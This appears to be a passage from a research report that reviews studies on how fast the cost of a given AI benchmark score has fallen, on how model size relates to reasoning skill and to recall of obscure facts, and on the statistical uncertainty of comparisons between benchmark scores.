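Gundlach and colleagues worked out the cost of whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price on the market at the time, which they recovered from archived pages of Artificial Analysis. For GPQA Diamond, this gave them 138 data points on 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the following equation:

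log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score *s* is log(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ measures how cost changes over time among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67 per year, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The table shows this yearly factor for three benchmarks.

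| Benchmark | Cost frontier | 90% interval | All models | Cost frontier, open-weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, overall, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval is so wide that the cost may not have fallen at all.

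Restricting the sample to the cost frontier makes prices look like they fell faster, because it drops new models that are worse value than older ones but keeps old models that were later beaten. This makes sense for a customer who always picks the best deal. Someone who chose a model for another reason, such as speed or its performance on other work, would have saved less.

To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score from these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.43 (1 / 0.7). Dividing 4.6 by this leaves about 3.2, and the same calculation for the mock AIME gives 3.3. Gundlach and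 colleagues attribute this remaining threefold annual fall to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

They use the difference between closed and open-weight models to estimate the effect of shrinking profit margins. With the table's figures for all cost-frontier models in place of closed ones, the yearly fall splits up as follows:

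| | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | × 1.4 | × 1.2 | = 5.3 |
| Mock AIME | 3.3 | × 1.4 | × 2.5 | = 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is similar on both benchmarks, whereas the estimate for competition varies a lot. Despite that agreement, the threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain, with a 90% interval on GPQA Diamond of 1.5 to 6.8. It also depends on the cost-frontier filter. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The estimate for algorithms is whatever remains after subtracting hardware, so it would also include a change in how fully hosting companies use their chips.

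Gundlach and colleagues also grouped the models by GPQA score and tracked the lowest prices in each group. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. The researchers suggest that high-scoring models may have benefited more from distillation or mixture-of-experts designs. But the difference between groups may well be the same slowdown that Roodman and Emberson described. Models reached the high scores only recently, so prices for those scores would still be in the early, fast phase of decline, while low scores had been available for years. Neither study separates the effect of a score's difficulty from the effect of how new it is.

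### The price of a token across the market

Zhu's study is closer to how a statistical agency measures inflation. Suppose a model costs $10 all year and a better one arrives in June, also at $10. A matched-model index stays flat because it compares each model only with its own earlier price. A hedonic index adjusts for quality, using an estimate of how much more customers pay for extra capability. If that estimate implies that a model as good as the new one would have cost $20 in January, the quality-adjusted price has halved.

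Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated the capability of 782 models from their scores on 64 benchmarks. The index comes from this regression, in which the month effects trace the price of a token at constant capability:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). Matched-model methods gave a fall of only 7% (0.07 in logarithms). The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from customers getting more capable models for similar money.

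Most of the change happened in a few months when new models came onto the market:

| Month in 2025 | Share of total fall | Models that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| February | 20% | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May | 14% | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September | 29% | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

Five of these six models are from OpenAI's small tiers. O3-mini accounted for about 13% of February's movement, compared with 34% for DeepSeek-R1. February's figure is also less clear-cut than the others because eight of the month's 15 entrants were older models new to the price records.

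From January to July 2026, the index rose by a net 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. OpenAI's small models fit this pattern, since GPT-5.4 mini and then Luna launched at higher prices than GPT-5 mini. Luna's price cut came at the end of the period and probably isn't in the data.

An earlier version of the study, from August, reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year. That version included data from August 2026, the only month for which Zhu used live web pages instead of archived ones. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared from the data in August, and nearly all of August's listings were new. But for the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. The apparent drop in August therefore came from the change of source, and the November version ends the main analysis in July.

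Zhu also withdrew the August version's result on the price per completed task. The new estimates range from a fall of 0.58 a year to a rise of 0.79, depending on the method and the months covered, and all the intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

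### What contamination does to the rate

A hedonic index needs a capability scale that means the same thing in 2024 and 2026. Zhu linked the years using ten "anchor" benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models. If the answers to an anchor have leaked into training data, newer models will score higher on it than their ability warrants, which will distort the scale.

To check for this, Zhu tested whether models of equal estimated capability but different release years did equally well on each anchor. Nine of the ten anchors could be tested, and six failed. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models, such as what their developers trained them to do.

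Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. The yearly fall in price changed much more under two of three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values (Zhu's chosen method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
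| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Ignore the uncertainty | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Two capability scales can rank models in the same order but give different rates of price decline, because the price index depends on how much the price rises with each unit of capability. If two models cost $1 and $4 and are one unit apart, each unit multiplies the price by four. If they are two units apart, each unit doubles it. A new model that offers one more unit at an unchanged price therefore lowers the quality-adjusted price by 75% on the first scale and by 50% on the second.

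Something similar happened in Zhu's data. If uncertainty is ignored, the average capability of models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on either scale, but removing the suspect anchors roughly halved the price of each standard deviation.

With Zhu's chosen method, the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 is well within the margin of error. Without the suspect anchors, two of the three intervals include zero. The most likely reading is therefore that the market-wide price per token has fallen slowly, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

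Contamination can also affect Roodman and Emberson's results. If a cheap new model was trained on the test questions, it passes the threshold earlier than it should, and the price of that score seems to drop. Tom's Hardware reports that costs fell more slowly on the benchmarks with randomised elements, which are harder to train for. Some of the 13-fold fall may therefore reflect models that are better at the tests but not at the underlying skills.

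### The rates on one scale

A 2025 Epoch AI study measured the price per token of models that reached a given score. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and by a factor of 40 per year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The table converts these results and those of the later studies to natural logarithms, so a rate twice as large means that the price halves in half the time.

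| What the price is for | Source | Yearly fall | Log fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, fastest-falling score | Epoch AI, 2025 | 900-fold | 6.80 | 1.2 months |
| Newly reached score | Roodman and Emberson | 75-fold | 4.32 | 1.9 months |
| GPQA run, highest-scoring models | Gundlach and colleagues | 31-fold | 3.43 | 2.4 months |
| Given score, on average | Roodman and Emberson | 13-fold | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
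| Token, slowest-falling score | Epoch AI, 2025 | 9-fold | 2.20 | 3.8 months |
| GPQA run, cost frontier | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3-fold | 1.67 | 5.0 months |
| Score reached two years ago | Roodman and Emberson | 4.7-fold | 1.54 | 5.4 months |
| GPQA run, lowest-scoring models | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.7-fold | 0.53 | 16 months |
| Token, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 0.51 | 16 months |
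| Token from the same model | Zhu | 1.07-fold | 0.07 | 10 years |

Roodman and Emberson followed the cheapest option while Zhu followed the whole market, but that difference alone explains little of the gap between 2.54 and 0.51. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell by 0.46 a year, slightly more slowly than the market-wide index. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84 a year.

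The level of performance matters more. All the studies that compare levels find that prices fell fastest at the highest levels. The median model of January 2025 was well behind the best, so its performance was already cheap and the price had less room to fall.

Measuring price per token rather than cost per task can make the rate of decline higher or lower. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as one reason they found smaller falls than Epoch AI's 2025 study. Reasoning models lowered the price per token needed for a given score, but they also used more tokens, so the cost of a run fell by less. More recently, token use has started to fall as well. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score eight months later with about an eighth as many tokens. Price per token leaves out that saving, so Zhu's rate probably understates how fast the cost of a task has fallen.

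Zhu's index also starts too late to include an earlier price drop. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

Finally, Zhu's index gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. Zhu had 2025 usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter for 56 models. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when weighted by usage (1.94 and 3.07 in natural logs). These rates are similar to Roodman and Emberson's, so the estimates differ much less for the models people were choosing than for the market as a whole, although the usage data cover only one marketplace in one year.

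The 13-fold rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for a customer who only needs a fixed level of performance and will switch whenever a better deal appears. It leaves out the cost of switching and, as a reader commented under Roodman and Bye's summary, the cost of checking the model's work. If a person has to approve each answer, the total cost of the work will fall much more slowly than the price of the answer.

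### Subsidy and competition

AI companies may be selling below cost, in which case falling prices would partly reflect subsidies from investors. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, raised this objection and expected the curve to be much flatter if it accounted for the companies' losses.

A constant subsidy would not affect the rate. If a company always charges half of what its models cost to run, its prices fall as fast as its costs. The subsidy would have to grow enormously to explain most of a 13-fold yearly fall. Over three years, that rate makes a score about 2,200 times cheaper. If companies charged the full cost at the start and only a tenth of it at the end, costs would still have fallen about 220-fold, or about 6-fold a year.

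Zhu's result is more vulnerable to companies pricing below cost. The index fell by a total of 0.76 over 18 months, which is slightly more than a halving. If companies had gone from charging the full cost to charging half of it, that alone would explain nearly all of the fall.

The prices of open-weight models are the best evidence that costs fell as well as prices, because a hosting company that didn't develop a model has less reason to sell it at a loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' cost-frontier sample, the price of a given score from these models fell more than 4-fold a year. Some hosts may still have lost money to attract customers. But Wani and colleagues estimated a cost of about 7 cents per million tokens for a small Gemma model on their own server, so very low prices can cover the cost of the hardware.

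Competition matters for individual price cuts. PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, but the efficiency gains it quantified at the time would have lowered its costs by only about 30%, which is less than a quarter of the cut on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among models that scored 40–60% on GPQA Diamond. Open-weight models did not share this drop, which also suggests that closed developers had been charging a premium.

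A developer can give up its profit margin on a given level of performance only once. But if each new level starts at a premium, as Roodman and Bye suggest, competition will keep making prices fall fast at first, even when the technology improves more slowly.

The cause of a price drop doesn't affect what customers of a commercial service pay today, though a company can raise a price it has been subsidising. Subsidies and margins are irrelevant to people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. The relevant rate of decline for them is the combined rate for algorithms and hardware, about 4.6-fold a year in the cost-frontier estimates.

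### The newest models cost more to run

The best available score has become more expensive to reach, even as the cost of a given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on their three benchmarks, the cost of running whichever model held the record at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

The cost of a given score can fall while the cost of a record score rises, because record-breaking models do more computation per question. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times as much. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case. In December 2024, it cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

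Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, up from $3.14 for Fable 5. The cost rose because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more, even though Anthropic had cut the price of storing input for reuse by 75%. Customers as a whole also used 25 times as many tokens as a year earlier, so lower token prices did not necessarily reduce their bills.

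Evaluation has become expensive too. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 to test nine models as agents on nine benchmarks. The cost of a single run varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the benchmarks. A university group may be able to afford thorough tests of a small model but not of the large model it supposedly matches, and would then have to rely on the score reported by the large model's developer.

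How much of AI's recent progress came from higher spending is harder to say, and seems to depend on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of the run. The adjustment roughly halved the measured rate of improvement among cost-frontier models on GPQA Diamond, but made little difference on the mock AIME. On the mock AIME, a model with a 10-cent budget did about as well as one with a one-dollar budget had three months earlier.

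Redwood Research reached a more optimistic conclusion about longer tasks. It found that the length of tasks AI can complete under a given cost limit doubled about every three months, even under the strictest limit it tested. This result may be too favourable, because at each length AI may succeed mostly on the tasks that are cheapest for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that when models improve by reasoning for longer, customers must pay more every time they use them. Epoch AI agreed but expected the extra cost to shrink, because the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly once a model has reached it.

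## Model-size studies: what fits into fewer parameters and what does not

Prices can fall without models getting smaller, so researchers measure directly how much performance fits into a given size by using open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. The size needed for a given score in mathematics, coding and general reasoning has fallen quickly, but the size needed to recall obscure facts has hardly changed.

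### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define the capability density of a model as:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

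Xiao and colleagues trained the reference family themselves. Its largest member had only 0.8 billion parameters, too few for a meaningful score on most benchmarks, so they worked in two steps. They first fitted a curve for a model's loss on the correct answers, given its parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

They then used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a benchmark score. To find a model's effective size, they reversed both steps, going from score to loss and then from loss to parameters, assuming that the reference model was trained on one trillion tokens.

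They applied this to 29 open base models (models before fine-tuning) on five benchmarks of academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By late 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The final version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

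At that rate, density grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or 10.8, in a year. If a score takes 70 billion parameters today, the densest model a year from now should need about 6.5 billion to match it. At two bytes per parameter, the memory required falls from 140 gigabytes, which takes a server with several chips, to 13, which fits on a good gaming computer. Some models beat the trend. MiniCPM's 2.4B model matched Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release with 34% of the parameters, compared with the 44% or so that the trend predicts. Most new models fall short of the trend because it follows only the densest ones.

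A smaller model takes less computation to run, but not necessarily to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a 6.5B model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about as much computation as a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) ask whether the whole trend might be explained by developers using ever more compute on small models. They also object to measuring large models against such tiny reference models.

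### How far to trust the doubling time

Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference family. Some developers tune their models towards well-known benchmarks, and many now add exam-style material to their pretraining data, which can then include test questions. Xiao and colleagues left out fine-tuned models partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that the problem remains and plan to switch to newly written tests. Where possible, they used the scores in developers' own reports.

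Even slight contamination can distort density a lot. Suppose the reference family gains 15 points for every tenfold increase in size. If a model gains five points from leaked questions, its effective size is overestimated by a factor of 10^(5/15), or about 2.2, equal to almost four months of progress on the trend. If contamination has become more common since 2023, the true doubling time is longer than 3.5 months.

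The team also has a stake in the result. Several members work for ModelBest, whose MiniCPM models are among the densest in the study.

Density also doesn't account for reasoning length. Xiao and colleagues tested base models with short worked answers, and suggest that a future version compare the computation spent on each answer instead of parameters. That would change how the 4B model that Yan and colleagues trained ranks, since it is very dense by parameters but may write very long answers. Answer length may also help explain why density grew nearly 11-fold a year while Gundlach and colleagues credited algorithms with only a threefold yearly fall in the cost of a benchmark run. Their costs include the number of tokens used, and small reasoning models often use more.

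### The storage limit on facts

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that density cannot keep growing like this for facts. A short general procedure can multiply any two numbers, so better training can fit more arithmetic into the same parameters. But nobody can derive the year a minor museum opened, so a model has to store it.

Earlier experiments that Li cites found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. This sets a minimum size:

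parameters ≥ bits of stored facts / bits per parameter

A 7B model can therefore hold between 14 and 28 billion bits, or 1.75 to 3.5 gigabytes. Storing a founding year takes 9 bits if there are about 500 plausible years, since 2⁹ is 512. If the model stored nothing else, it would have room for 1.6 to 3.1 billion founding years.

Actual models store far fewer facts than this limit allows. Names and titles take more bits than years, the same parameters also have to store grammar and skills, and most obscure facts appear too rarely in the training text for a small model to learn them. The limit means a 7B model can't hold everything stored in a trillion-parameter model filled to capacity. It doesn't explain why the 7B model lacks any particular fact, and it allows a small model to specialise in the facts of one field.

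The limit also shows that the amount of factual knowledge stored per parameter could not keep doubling every 3.5 months. If a model already stores 2 bits per parameter, a year of doubling at that rate would raise this to 21.5 bits, but computers normally use only 16 bits to represent a parameter. Models that haven't filled their capacity could still improve for a while, so finding out whether they have been improving requires measurement.

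### Testing models on obscure facts

Li first published the probes in April 2026 and later revised them. They consist of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that almost no model can recall. GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions, most of them easy. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work. Li wrote or added the other 97 to balance the easier tiers, and excluded questions whose answers a model could calculate.

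The questions are divided into seven tiers according to which of six models, ordered by increasing size, answer them correctly. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li averaged each model's accuracy over the seven tiers and fitted a line to the results for 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

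Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, or about five points per doubling, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. The effect was strongest on moderately obscure facts. In the easiest tier, a model ten times larger scored only 7 points higher, because small models already answered most questions correctly. In the fourth tier, it scored 30 points higher.

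To look for a trend over time, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

In this sample, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by 0.149, so a density that doubles every 3.5 months should add 0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 each month. Li puts that prediction at +0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was +0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this trend means that a model scores about as well on knowledge as one 27% larger did a year earlier. Even the top of the interval implies less than a doubling per year, while density doubling every 3.5 months grows 10.8-fold.

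Refusals could hide some progress, because if newer models decline to answer more often, their scores fall even when they know more. But the first version of the probes penalised wrong answers, which favours cautious models, and its trend was also flat. Sturb and LawrenceC re-ran that version, adjusting for developer and model family, and found no specification that came close to the predicted growth. They add that the result doesn't refute the Densing Law in general, because Xiao and colleagues weren't measuring the recall of rare facts.

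In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge and active parameters only 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. However, Sturb and LawrenceC note that the active counts fall in a narrow range, mostly 10 to 40 billion, which makes any relationship with knowledge harder to see. When they compared how well each count predicts the other, the typical error was only about 13% larger with active parameters. If Li is right, a mixture-of-experts model can have the knowledge of a large model while using only as much compute as a small one, though it still needs a large model's memory.

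### Why small models match on some tests and not others

OpenAI's table of evaluation results lets readers compare small and large models on three kinds of test, including MATH and SimpleQA. MATH consists of competition math problems. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, on subjects from science to video games, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
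|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 75.7% | 42.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.9% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 95.8% | 67.6% | 13.0% |
| o3, high effort | 98.1% | 83.4% | 48.6% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 98.2% | 81.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 66.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.4% | 65.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% |

Each mini model scored within about two points of its larger counterpart on mathematics and science, or beat it, but trailed it by 25 to 29 points on factual questions. GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason before answering, got more than four times as many factual questions right as o3-mini but scored nearly eight points lower on GPQA.

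More reasoning did not clearly improve o3-mini's recall of facts. Between low and high effort, its GPQA score rose by 9.6 points, but its SimpleQA score rose by only 0.8, which could be due to chance. Li found a similar pattern on the probes. Across 30 pairs of models with reasoning on and off, reasoning added an average of 2.3 points, mostly on facts of medium difficulty, and made no difference in the most obscure tier. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts it has partly learned, but not facts it never learned.

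SimpleQA probably exaggerates the gap that an ordinary user would notice, because OpenAI designed the test to be hard for its best models (*Introducing SimpleQA*). Small models do much better on facts that many texts repeat. For a subset of Li's Wikidata questions, the number of people who read the relevant Wikipedia page correlated strongly (0.77) with the number of models that answered correctly.

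GPQA requires both reasoning and knowledge, and very small models are weaker on it. The weakness is clearer after correcting for guessing. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model kept 70% of R1's score on AIME 2024 but 52% of R1's above-chance score on GPQA. For the 32B model, the figures were 91% and 80%. Yan and colleagues' 4B model showed the same pattern when compared with o3-mini.

O3-mini and o4-mini show much less of this weakness, which may be because they have more parameters than those open models. GPQA also mostly requires textbook science, which appears in many texts and so fits into a medium-sized model more easily than a fact like a museum's opening date. The questions are multiple choice, and recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

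Li's figures complicate the idea that GPQA sits halfway between reasoning and recall. They show how fast scores rose among open-weight models of the same size:

| Benchmark | Gain per month | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.99 points | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 points | 25 |
| MMLU | 0.58 points | 30 |
| SimpleQA | 0.03 points | 10 |

GPQA scores rose fastest, at about 24 points a year. Early open models scored near the guessing rate on GPQA, which left more room to improve than on MMLU, and over this period developers began training models to reason at length. Small models improved quickly on GPQA even though it requires a moderate amount of knowledge. The comparison includes no competition mathematics, so it can't be used to tell whether GPQA lags behind AIME.

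Results on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of public facts about people, resemble those on SimpleQA. In the system card, OpenAI reported that o3-mini answered 21.7% correctly. A later OpenAI table, quoted by Willison (2025), lists 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* attributes o4-mini's lower score to its size, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to make up more.

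The gap persisted in the GPT-5 generation. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 55% with reasoning, its mini version at 22% and nano at 11%. GPT-5 mini's score was close to that of o4-mini, which scored 24%, but it answered only 26% of the questions wrong, compared with 75% for o4-mini. If both rates are shares of all questions, GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half of them and o4-mini almost none. Training can teach a small model to decline questions without adding any facts, and declining makes the model much safer to rely on.

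Small models are likely to match a large model's ability at mathematics or competitive coding soon, but not its knowledge of rare facts. A developer who wants to show that a small model can replace a large one should therefore include a test of factual recall.

Security may be an exception to the rule that larger models do at least as well as smaller ones. In *Condensing Law of Security Information*, Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that scores on a security benchmark peaked at an intermediate model size. They argue that large models "correct" the odd details that give an attack away. But they tested only 12 models, which also differed in many ways besides size, so the peak may have another cause.

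### Estimating the size of closed models

Because knowledge tracks size so closely, Li also used the probes to estimate the parameter counts of closed models. He matched each model's accuracy to a point on the fitted line and read off the corresponding size. The usual alternative, inferring size from a model's speed and price, can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The estimates have changed a great deal with the method, as those for GPT-5.5 show:

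| Source | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Much of the first drop came from removing one scoring rule. Li's first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer but raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. Raising negative scores to zero helped small models, which guess more. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed this rule, the small models' scores fell and the line became steeper, so a high score corresponded to fewer parameters. They also removed 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong. In a reply to their post, Li wrote that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days and that no single estimate was honest given the spread.

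The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, and its intervals extend about threefold in either direction. These intervals may still be too narrow, since Sturb and LawrenceC's estimate fell outside the first version's interval. Above one trillion parameters, Li's line is also based on very few open models.

Refusals can also make a model look smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which on Li's line would make it about 22 times smaller. The lower score is more likely due to refusals, since Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds, including those for Anthropic's Haiku models and GPT-5 mini and nano.

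This limits what the probes can show about cheap commercial tiers, because a low score may mean few parameters or many refusals. Li also found that models sold as "Flash" often contain nearly as much knowledge as the "Pro" models above them, which would fit a mixture-of-experts design with many total parameters and few active ones. The probes are better for ranking models that refuse about equally often than for determining whether o3-mini's successors have few parameters.

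### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store facts it can look up. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes how the models can search the web several times, changing the query if the first results don't help. Earlier research that Li cites found that looking up unpopular facts works when a model can't recall them. Search could therefore close much of the gap on tests like SimpleQA.

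Looking something up costs more than answering from memory. At o4-mini's prices, a 200-token answer from memory costs about 0.09 cents. Reading 10,000 tokens of web pages first adds 1.1 cents, before any search fee, and the customer has to wait for the pages to load. This hardly matters for a single question, but an agent that looks something up at every step may lose much of the small model's price advantage.

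Search also helps only if the model detects that it lacks a fact. O4-mini's 75% rate of wrong answers without search suggests that it often doesn't. A chemist who has never heard of a side reaction won't search for it, and a small model has the same problem when a task depends on a fact that the question doesn't mention. When the model does search, the page it finds may be wrong. A small model running offline can use a downloaded reference library instead of the web, but it still has to identify what to look up.

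## Independent tests and safety evaluations of small models

Most of the scores used to claim that a small model matches a larger one come from the company that makes one of the two models. Outside testers have checked some of these scores and have also tested small models on longer tasks and on safety, where matching a larger model in mathematics or science does not guarantee similar results. Chance can create or hide a gap between two scores, so a tie, or a gap no larger than chance would produce, is weak evidence of how the models compare.

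### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual measure of uncertainty is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 6.7 percentage points for a score of 84% on the 30 AIME problems and 3.0 points for a score of 77% on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so these models' success rates on similar questions could be anywhere from 71% to 97% in mathematics and from 71% to 83% in science.

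A comparison contains two such errors. If two models took separate sets of questions, the gap between them would have to exceed about 19 points on AIME or 8 points on GPQA to be significant at the usual 5% level. In practice, both models answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to defeat both. The uncertainty then depends on *d*, the number of questions that only one of the models got right:

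standard error of the gap ≈ √d / n

If two models disagree on 20 GPQA questions, with one right and the other wrong on each, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a gap of 4.5 points would be meaningful. As a rule of thumb, a GPQA gap under four points means little and one over eight is probably real. Judging a gap in between requires the number of disagreements, which developers seldom publish. AIME has too few problems for this formula. If each model makes one attempt, a meaningful gap is at least 20 points, which requires one model to solve six problems that the other missed and miss none that the other solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance 3.1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶).

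By this standard, the published AIME and GPQA scores can't distinguish o3-mini from o1, or o4-mini from o3, but they don't show that the models are equal either. Assuming the errors in the two scores are independent, o3-mini's true GPQA score could be anywhere from nine points below o1's to seven points above it. To establish that two models scoring near 77% are within two points of each other, a tester would need about 3,400 questions, or around 1,000 if the models' results differed on only a tenth of them. O3-mini's weakness on factual recall is much better established, because SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions and the gap is more than 30 times its standard error.

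Many evaluators run a small benchmark several times and average the results, which removes only part of the error. Suppose a model solves 24 of the 30 AIME problems 95% of the time and the other six 40% of the time, for an average of 84%. The error has one part from the choice of problems and another from luck on each attempt:

standard error² = 0.0484 / 30 + 0.086 / (30 × runs)

| Runs | Standard error |
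|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points |
| 64 | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 4.0 points |

Running the test ten times instead of once helps a good deal, but further runs add almost nothing, because they can show only which of two models is better at these 30 problems, not which is better at competition mathematics in general.

The intervals in o3-mini's system card cover only the second part of the error. OpenAI also warns that they can be too narrow when a model succeeds or fails almost every time. O3-mini's score of 0% on reproducing engineers' code changes is an extreme case, because resampling a set of failures always gives 0%.

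### Checking developers' scores

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on the best available model from each of eight developers and compared the results with published scores. Seven of those scores came from the developers themselves:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
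| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

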